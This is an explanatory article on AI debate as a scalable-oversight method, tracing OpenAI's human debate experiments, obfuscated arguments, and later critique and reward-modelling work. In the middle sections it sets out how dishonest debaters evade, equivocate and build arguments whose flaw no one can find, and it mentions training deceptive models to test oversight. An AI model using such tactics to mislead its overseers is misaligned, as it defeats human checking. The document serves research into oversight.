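# Why research groups diverged on whether to keep pursuing AI debate after mixed results

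## What AI debate is and how an experiment on it is scored

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that their overseers cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tested it with people and with language models, with mixed results. Judges sometimes do much better after a debate than they would unaided, and sometimes no better. OpenAI stopped its human experiments around 2020, while groups at New York University, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute carried on. The groups disagree partly about what the scores from these experiments mean.

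### The problem and the protocol

Developers train AI assistants largely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if these people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this trains models merely to sound truthful.

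Scalable oversight refers to methods that try to fix this by helping a person or a weaker model give accurate feedback to a more capable system, usually by having AI do part of the checking. Google DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight". Irving and colleagues start with tasks a person can demonstrate, then move to tasks a person can't demonstrate but can recognise as well done, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that objection. Debate lets the systems continue this exchange.

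The 2018 protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The instruction can be as simple as choosing whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the game is zero-sum. Training consists of many such games between copies of the same system, much as AlphaZero learned Go.

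The purpose of the argument is to produce the reward, so after training, developers can stop at step 2 and take the answer. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments instead assign the correct answer to one (the honest debater) and a wrong answer to the other (the dishonest debater), which lets researchers count how often the honest debater wins.

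AI debate depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater that lies will tend to lose to a copy of itself that exposes the lie, and training should push both towards honesty. Irving and colleagues said that whether the assumption holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### Why one path can be enough

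Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. Alice states the final result and the intermediate result after step 512. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error. Bob challenges the first half if the midpoint result is wrong and the second half if it is right. Alice then states the midpoint result of the challenged half, which leaves 256 steps on either side, and Bob chooses again. Each choice halves the number of steps, so ten choices lead to a single step, which the judge checks to settle the debate.

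The calculation is like a binary tree with 1,024 leaves, and the judge has seen one of them. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's human debates, said on the AI risk research podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater has the tree in its head while the other searches for a flawed leaf. The number of choices grows much more slowly than the number of steps, so a calculation with about a million steps would need only twenty choices.

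But Bob has to know which half contains the flaw. If there is one bad step and he picks a half at random each time, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the flaw. OpenAI's human experiments later encountered this obstacle.

The 2018 paper generalises the example with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A polynomial-time judge is one whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, which is the usual formal criterion for "feasible". PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with limited turns, and simulating a deterministic process for an exponential number of steps.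 Irving and colleagues show that with optimal debaters and polynomially many statements, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

The argument is short. Write *H* for the judge's verdict on a question *q* and the statements *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on. Alice wins if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

that is, if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. With no debaters, the judge can answer only what it can work out itself. One adviser extends this to problems whose solutions the judge can check (the class NP). Each extra round adds another "there exists" or "for all", and a polynomial number of them yields exactly PSPACE.

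The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge with limited computing power who never makes a mistake. No real system or person meets these assumptions, and Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". Barnes and Christiano later concluded in *Debate update* that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only the conclusions it has enough computing power to verify. So we can predict little from the theorem about how debates between actual language models will go.

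Debate is closely related to iterated amplification, which Christiano and others developed at about the same time. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, a model answers them, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the result until it can take on harder questions. Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better. Both methods depend on breaking a large argument into small pieces, but they differ mainly in who does this. In debate, an opponent looks for the weak piece, while in basic amplification a person, or a model imitating one, has to think of the right subquestions.

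### Baselines, ceilings and the share of the gap closed

A typical experiment gives the judge a question with two possible answers and measures how often the judge picks the right one. That accuracy means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the accuracy under other conditions. The accuracies below are invented.

| Condition | What the judge has | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
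| Naive baseline | The question and two answers | 52% | 0% |
| Consultancy | One adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time | 59% | 17% |
| Debate | Two debaters arguing for opposite answers | 73% | 50% |
| Full-information ceiling | The source text itself | 94% | 100% |

The last column uses a formula that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call Performance Gap Recovered:

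share of gap closed = (debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

Here that is (73 − 52) / (94 − 52), or 21/42. The formula makes tasks of different difficulty comparable, but it is unreliable when the gap is small. With a baseline of 80% and a ceiling of 84%, a two-point difference, which is about one standard error on 400 questions, would count as half the gap. Some tasks also have no hidden text to hand over, so they have no measured ceiling.

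Many of the positive claims about debate are claims that it beat consultancy. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single expert whom the judge cannot trust argues for an answer and takes questions. The expert is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also tried open consultancy, in which the expert argues for whichever answer it would have chosen itself. On their text questions without a hidden article, the expert chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 84%. That judge would still approve all of the expert's mistakes, which a training signal should not do. Kenton and colleagues would consider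 it strong evidence for debate if debate clearly beat the naive baseline and, ideally, matched the score the judge gets from reading the text. I would treat a win over consultancy alone as much weaker evidence.

A win over consultancy alone is a good deal weaker than that.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the judge was or how long the debate took. Michael and colleagues therefore had judges report probabilities, and scored them by log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues three times and finishes at 80% scores about −0.47, and one who stops at once on 50% scores −1. The time penalty matters because in an endless debate the debaters could quote the entire hidden text, leaving no information gap between them and the judge to study.

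### Hidden texts, weaker judges and untrained debaters

In 2018 no AI system could argue in natural language well enough to outclass a human judge, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. In their first experiment, the debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. The judge was 59.4% accurate with six random pixels and 88.9% accurate with six pixels chosen in a debate. The lying debater had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. Without that rule, accuracy in the debates fell to 74.4%.

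This design, information asymmetry, became the standard one. In its later form, the debaters read a story and the judge sees only their arguments and short verified quotations. The design is practical because the debaters are certain to know more than the judge, and giving the judge the story shows the ceiling on the judge's accuracy. But the judge lacks facts, and a few honest quotations may be enough to help such a judge do better than guessing. That gain may not carry over to a judge who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work.

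The alternative is a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the debaters are more able than the judge. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, but harder to set up. The judge can attempt the question alone, so the naive baseline is often high, and researchers need an independent reason to think the debaters are better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on benchmark rankings. They used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and weaker models or non-expert people as judges. They asked each judge for an answer before the debate instead of running a separate baseline group. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers aimed for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

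All the language-model experiments described so far are inference-only, meaning that researchers prompt existing models to debate without training them to win. Irving and colleagues proposed debate training, which would reward a model for winning the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues say that prompted debates are a proxy for the behavior that training would produce, which is what matters. A prompted model may argue badly for a false answer because its developers trained it to be honest, which would make debate look better than it is. It may also miss refutations that a trained debater would find, which would make debate look worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training by testing whether debate gives a weak judge better reward labels for a stronger model's answers.

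### What a null result leaves open

If judges do no better with a debate than without one, the judge may be the reason. Irving and colleagues worried from the start about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the paper, conceded that humans might be poor judges. The choice of judge can also change whether accuracy rises or falls. With the same debater model, Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

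The debaters may also be too weak. When Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong, the most common cause was that the honest debater made a poor case. The task can be unsuitable, either because the judge hardly needs help or because the debaters have no evidence that the judge can verify. Finally, debate's central assumption may be wrong, and on the questions that matter a good lie may be no harder to defend than to refute.

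Judge accuracy looks much the same in all four cases, but each calls for a different next step: training the judges, training the debaters, changing the task, or abandoning the protocol. Someone who believes in debate can nearly always find a reason to choose one of the first three. A null result will rarely prove that person wrong until researchers have tested well-trained debaters with competent judges on suitable tasks.

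The groups, in the order in which they took up debate:

- **OpenAI, 2018 to about 2020:** the original proposal, followed by debates between people.
- **New York University, 2022 to 2023:** human debates on QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions, with two null results and then a positive one.
- **Anthropic, 2023 to 2024:** language models as debaters, partly in collaboration with University College London and others.
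- **Google DeepMind, from 2024:** weaker language models judging stronger ones across nine tasks.
- **UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute), from 2025:** theoretical work on protocols that could withstand obfuscated arguments.

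## OpenAI's human debate experiments, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI used people as debaters because the models of 2018 could not argue well enough to test the idea. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell proposed debates between two people with a third as judge, and hoped to apply the lessons to machines later. In OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the paper, which had the same title, they wrote that the research was just starting and that OpenAI was hiring social scientists to work on it full time. Over the next two years, the researchers found several tricks that helped dishonest debaters and wrote a rule against each, until they found one they could not counter.

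### From photographs to physics puzzles

After its experiment with handwritten digits, OpenAI moved on to photographs of cats and dogs. Two people saw the photograph and argued over which animal it showed. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel from each debater. The honest debater won most of these informal games by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions, until a single pixel could expose the lie. Irving and Askell gave these results little weight because the honest side's advantage might not carry over to AI debaters. A judge could ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming details of the picture, for example, and a human liar would struggle to invent them fast enough.

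The OpenAI researchers also tried debates about theoretical computer science with lay judges. One debate was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, which roughly means whether random numbers ever make an infeasible problem feasible. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and a second set of judges read only the finished transcript so that hesitations would not give the liar away.

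Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve judges above some threshold of ability and make those below it worse. They called this an intuition and said it was unclear which side of the threshold people fall on.

A team at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans took up the work in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, their account of those six months, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist to answer questions. Paying the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers. If no set of rules can make a human expert helpful to a layperson, it will probably be difficult to find one that works on a system with superhuman expertise.

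The team first planned a conventional experiment. Debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy with the naive baseline and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. It dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But the debates still did not work reliably with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour.

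The team replaced its planned statistical comparisons with a target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read and decide, and dishonest answers should seem fundamentally disadvantaged to everyone involved. A rise in accuracy from 55% to 65% might have counted as a success under the original plan but would fall short of this target. Checking progress against the target was also much faster than running statistical comparisons. From then on, the team looked for ways to break the protocol. It ran debates, found a dishonest strategy that worked, described it precisely, wrote a rule against it, and tried again. Most groups that later tested debate went back to comparing it with baselines.

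The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful understanding but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater takes up the volume that the ice cube displaced.

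The team had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read. It preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts, so the debates test a capability gap between judge and debaters. Good questions were hard to find. One about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly showed what happens, but no debater or experimenter could find a compelling explanation of why. Other questions turned out to be underspecified once someone tried to argue for the wrong answer.

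### The tricks and the rules against them

In free-text debates, dishonest debaters gained an advantage by ignoring questions, claiming not to understand them, or changing the subject. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question.

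The team responded by dividing debates into structured rounds. Both debaters write at the same time, each giving two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. One challenged objection then becomes the whole subject of the next round. The judge decides the debate by choosing the winner of the final round, which should concern a very narrow claim. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

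This let a dishonest debater make several claims that were all true but misleading together, which left the honest debater with no false claim to challenge. The team responded by adding a question to every round: which answer was better, given everything the two sides had said in that round? The honest debater could pursue that question and explain why the true claims did not support the conclusion. The team also began asking which of two answers was better instead of whether claims were true, because the truth of some sentences, such as "the king of France is bald", depends on how one reads them.

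Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In the iceberg problem, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and the air, or only the ice that remains. The displacement of the remaining ice increases, but the total displacement does not. If the honest debater challenged the claim about displacement, the dishonest debater claimed to mean the ice alone, and if challenged about the spilling, claimed to mean the whole iceberg. Honest debaters often failed to explain this switch in 250 characters to someone who did not know the physics.

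The solution, cross-examination, would be easy with AI systems. The system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack. An honest opponent can ask several times, then attack whichever part the answers make false if they agree, or show the judge the contradiction if they don't. Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, which was impossible. When Christiano described the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, she suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater.

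Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Two rounds later the dispute has narrowed to whether there are two primes "between 5 and 10". There are two only if the range includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice, because it also belongs to the range below. If the range excludes 5, the only prime in it is 7. Cross-examination makes the debater choose a definition before knowing which error the opponent will attack.

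Since people can't be copied, the team designed substitutes for cross-examining a copy of a debater. In one, if an answer surprises the opponent, both debaters return to the original statement and restart the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. In another, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean. The team also worried about training with cross-examination, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to a copy of itself on the other side while staying consistent with its own copies. They suspected that this game has no stable equilibrium.

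A dishonest debater could also stall. If chance decided who picked the next topic, that debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could assess. A protocol that mostly produced draws would be useless for training, so the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times and regain the points by winning, while a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points and finds nothing.

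The last of the main changes dealt with probabilities. Suppose that a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team switched to a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score for reporting the right probability. One such rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater then averages

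0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10,

and the dishonest debater averages

0.98 ln 0.9999 + 0.02 ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.18.

Training would reward this average score instead of the number of wins.

By August 2020 the team wanted outsiders to attack the protocol. Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and believed a dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI paid $30 an hour. The judges were again Mechanical Turk workers, who had five minutes to judge the final round. The team now screened them, requiring each judge to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them. If the protocol survived, the team planned to recruit more attackers or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

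### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

These rules help only if the honest debater knows which claim to challenge. Barnes had found a case in 2019 where she did not, while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But reasonable steps seemed to lead from the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to the conclusion that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

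A judge might have preferred the argument about perpetual motion because it was simpler, but the team did not want to depend on that preference. Debate is supposed to work in subjects where the judge can assess only a small claim and cannot weigh two large arguments against each other.

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately. As far as they could tell, it was possible for all of the physics questions they had been studying. They credited Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier. What was new was how readily it came up when people debated in ordinary language, in a form that looked much like honest argument. Their recipe is roughly this:

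1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim is substantial enough that, if it is false and you may assume it anyway, it helps your case.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
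6. Do the same for the claims you now have to defend, many times over.

Eventually you are either defending something true or have accumulated enough false assumptions to defend nearly anything.

Their version in formal logic makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose that *F* is false and a debater wants to prove it. The debater picks some unrelated *A* that is 50% likely to be true, and claims both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". One of these must be false, but nobody who is unsure about *A* can tell which. The debater then splits each claim in two in the same way, using further 50% propositions *B* and *C*. There are now four claims:

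| Claim | When it is false | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *B* ⇒ *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true | 25% |
| (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* | *A* and *B* are both false | 25% |
| *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* and *C* are both true | 25% |
| (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is false | 25% |

Exactly one of the four is false, whatever the truth about *A*, *B* and *C*. After ten rounds of splitting, one of 1,024 claims is false. The honest debater knows for certain that the argument fails, but is no better than chance at finding the false claim.

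Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has managed to find. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater uses a primality test, which can show that a number has factors without finding them, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that the debaters are about equally unsure of the two claims. The honest debater can say only that at least one claim is wrong, because reliably knowing which would amount to being able to factor RSA-2048. But the dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake they cannot locate.

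They did not believe that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring an enormous number. If no one found a mistake, that would then be evidence for the proof but little evidence about the dishonest argument. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart in this way.

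The judge cannot reject every long argument in which one small error would be fatal, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments for two of their physics problems. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side. An honest debater may know the answer through a shortcut or an intuition, but still need a long argument to explain it to someone who does not share it. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two sides apart, because almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are correct, as are all those in the honest one.

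If an argument has 10,000 steps and one flaw, checking 100 steps at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability would take 9,500 checks. With 100 flaws, the same 100 checks would find at least one about 64% of the time. So random checking works if the argument is short, or if its conclusion would be wrong only when many steps are flawed. Barnes and Christiano point out that if we can check enough steps for this to work, we do not need a complicated debate. Both debaters can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them.

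One reader of their post suggested a debate about whether the dishonest argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach makes things messy and another keeps them clean, but be unable to prove it to a layperson.

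### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

In theory, debate could do much more. Irving and colleagues' 2018 result covers problems in PSPACE, and the OpenAI team used cross-examination to extend it to NEXP, an even larger class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. By analogy, people could trust a conclusion if they could follow some argument for it step by step, even if the whole argument was far too long for anyone to read. The team hoped that real debaters, despite their limited computing power, would have clever ways of representing a huge argument and could spell out only the part that mattered to the judge.

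Barnes and Christiano came to regard this hope as "overly optimistic". They revised their claim to say that we can trust only what the honest debater has the computing power to verify. This claim has a counterpart in complexity theory. If the debaters can do only polynomial-time computations, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is all-powerful but may lie, hands over one written proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers. The proof has to be short enough for Arthur to check, whereas the original hope was to rely on arguments exponentially longer than that.

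The reason is clearest in an argument where every step must hold and neither debater has any idea where the flaw is. The opponent's choices are then no better than random ones and could be replaced by them without loss. Barnes told Filan that the situation was less clear for arguments with alternative routes to the same conclusion, and that the team was still not sure it had got all the proofs right.

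This matters outside complexity theory because experts know many things that they cannot prove to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer much more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Experts use concepts that shorten their arguments, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. An AI system that has learned from a lot of data would be in a similar position. In principle, it could defend a rule of thumb by claiming that the rule worked on each half of its training data and inviting its opponent to challenge one half, but neither debater will remember the results in that much detail.

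The problem also affects iterated amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a question split into subquestions, some of which the model cannot answer. The resulting tree of answers can look as good as a sound one unless someone unpacks all of it.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that obfuscated arguments might be "an important quantitative limitation" for both methods, but they did not conclude that debate had failed. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, though those arguments might have to be small relative to the computation used in training. Since they believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that small, they saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, which the UK AI Security Institute later tried to do. The other was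 to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each case through debate.

They had been thinking about the second option, which they wrote was "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research than through human experiments." Their main idea was imitative generalisation, in which people judge whether the rules a model draws from its data are plausible. Suppose every husky in a set of training photographs is standing in snow. A model might learn to recognise snow, but a person who knows nothing about breeds would still find "a husky is a picture with snow in it" an unlikely rule. Barnes said in 2021 that they did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work.

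### How strong the evidence was

None of the three posts about the project, from the 2019 write-up to the December 2020 update, includes figures for how often judges picked the right answer, a success rate against the 90% target, or results from the outside attackers whom Barnes tried to recruit. The team dropped the planned comparison with two baselines and published no other controlled comparison. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but they did not measure by how much. The project therefore does not show whether debate improves judgement.

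The evidence for obfuscated arguments was also informal. The team built and studied examples, but did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws or whether judges could tell the dishonest arguments from honest ones. Barnes told Filan that the team had "eyeballed" the arguments and had not established the point in a way that other people should necessarily believe. She still thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped.

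She wanted someone to run the experiment properly, but doubted that a reassuring result with people would prove much. People do not usually think in obfuscated arguments and may be bad at inventing them, while a model trained to win debates might become very good at it. This is a reason to move to machine-learning experiments, even for someone who thinks the human evidence was too limited.

Barnes also explained why they had studied debate, which helps explain the decision to stop. She mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems by debate, and she believed Christiano felt the same. They expected to use something more like amplification, and studied debate because it has much the same limitations and is far easier to try out with people. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, while an amplification tree with 30 questions needs 30 people, each of whom sees only one part of the problem.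 She thought Irving took debate more seriously as a method developers would eventually use.

Barnes valued the rules themselves less than learning which problems a change of rules could fix. She said the team moved on to other things once it was "sufficiently convinced" that obfuscated arguments were a real limitation. In April 2021 she was still at OpenAI but no longer working on debate.

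## OpenAI after 2020: departures and the turn to model-written critiques

OpenAI stopped running debates between people but kept studying how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems. By February 2021, the three people who wrote the 2018 debate paper had all left the company. The remaining researchers, under a new leader, trained models to write critiques of other models' answers, which is roughly a debate that stops after one reply.

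### Who left, and where they went

Irving, who had led the Reflection team at OpenAI, left first and went on to lead the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*. In April 2024 he moved to what is now the UK AI Security Institute because he thought that progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI, and that he could do more good in government than on a company's safety team.

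Amodei was the next to leave. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that, after nearly five years at the company, he was starting a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". The project became Anthropic, and Askell, who had written with Irving about AI safety's need for social scientists, also joined.

Christiano left at the end of January 2021, according to his post on the Alignment Forum. In April he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021) that he was working full-time on a new non-profit. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session that began on 30 April 2021, he wrote that he left largely to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment", and that he would probably have gone sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. He later told TIME that returning to theory was "definitely the biggest thing", and that the timing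 had to do with his collaborators leaving to found Anthropic, which gave him less reason to stay.

Barnes had come to OpenAI from DeepMind, where she had been research assistant to the chief scientist, Shane Legg, as discussed in her AXRP interview. She later moved to evaluation work at ARC Evals, testing whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals was a project of Christiano's new organisation and later became the independent group METR, according to METR's page about Christiano.

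Several of the researchers who left took debate to the groups that later pursued it. Irving worked at DeepMind and then at the UK institute, and Amodei co-founded Anthropic. New York University took up the idea without hiring any of the 2018 authors. Samuel Bowman, who led the work there, described his group's programme in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, as a fork of the ideas in the 2018 paper, and credited a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to write it up. But Christiano and Barnes, who knew the method as well as anyone, went on to work mainly on other things.

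### Did the results end debate at OpenAI?

Barnes moved on from the human experiments because of obfuscated arguments. It is unclear whether these also made OpenAI give up debate as a method. OpenAI did not mention debate in its December 2020 announcement, and Christiano did not mention debate's results in either of his explanations for leaving.

The timing suggests a connection. Barnes and Christiano had just suggested machine-learning experiments or theory as the next step, and Christiano then went on to work on theory while OpenAI ran machine-learning experiments. But this connection is an inference, and the departures alone could account for much of the change. Christiano wrote in his 2021 answers that he had spent years at OpenAI largely to help build a team that applied the best available methods to state-of-the-art models. That team continued after he left, and its new leader had his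 own plan for supervising such models.

Some of the people who had worked on debate stayed at OpenAI and moved to the work on critiques. Long Ouyang was one of the four main researchers named in Barnes and colleagues' write-up, and William Saunders had built the web interface for the debates. Both co-wrote OpenAI's first major paper on critiques, in 2022.

### Recursive reward modelling

The new leader was Jan Leike, who joined from DeepMind in early 2021. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written while he was there, proposed a research programme that began with learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent to maximise it. This method works only if the user can tell good behaviour from bad.

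Recursive reward modelling is meant to help people evaluate AI systems on tasks that are too hard for them to judge on their own. Developers first train an assistant on a task that people can evaluate unaided, such as pointing out bugs in code. A person with this assistant then evaluates a system that does something harder, and that system can in turn help people evaluate something harder still. As *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the scheme, only the first system learns from human feedback alone.

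The method relies on evaluation being easier than generation. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, in July 2023, Leike told Filan that people are bad at finding bugs in code but can usually recognize one when a critique points it out. The starting point is ordinary RLHF, in which human evaluators have no assistant, and a critique model is the simplest assistant to add.

That first step looks a lot like the first two turns of a debate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared the two:

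| Method | What people judge | What earns the answering model a reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Answers, unaided | People find no flaw |
| Two-step debate | Critiques of answers | No critique that people judge to be valid |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Critiques, and then answers with a critique model's help | People find no flaw even with help |

In terms of complexity theory, the two methods have the same reach for the same number of steps. Let *H*(*q*, *a*, *c*) = 1 mean that a person looks at question *q*, answer *a* and critique *c* and finds the critique invalid. Two steps then cover questions of the form

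∃*a* ∀*c* *H*(*q*, *a*, *c*) = 1,

that is, whether there is an answer that survives every possible critique. This is the 2018 debate formula cut off after two statements. A third step would add critiques of critiques.

A debate judge only has to rule on the disputed point, whereas in recursive reward modelling the person still rates the whole answer, with the critique as advice. A critique can therefore help without being decisive, but the person has to combine all the considerations into one rating, which debate was designed to avoid.

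Filan worried that if people cannot tell good answers from answers that merely sound good, training might also produce critiques that merely sound good, and each new assistant would then reinforce the mistake. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model and measuring how much effort it took to get past the oversight. Debate partly addresses the problem because it gives someone an incentive to rebut a bad critique, which is missing when there is only a single critique.

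### Self-critiquing models

Saunders and colleagues trained language models both to write answers and to criticise them. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story. They collected more than 6,000 questions with summaries, covering over 2,000 passages. They trained the models to imitate human demonstrations and did not use reinforcement learning.

In the main experiment, paid evaluators wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by the model. The summaries came from the model, from a person trying to write a good one, or from a person who had planted a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Unlike the judges in a hidden-text debate, the evaluators could read the passage, though they were told to read only as much as they needed.

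Evaluators with model assistance found about 50% more critiques. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This might only be because people accept whatever faults a model suggests. The planted flaws are a better test because the person who wrote the summary knew what was wrong with it. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, give or take about 5 points. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the additional critiques were mostly valid.

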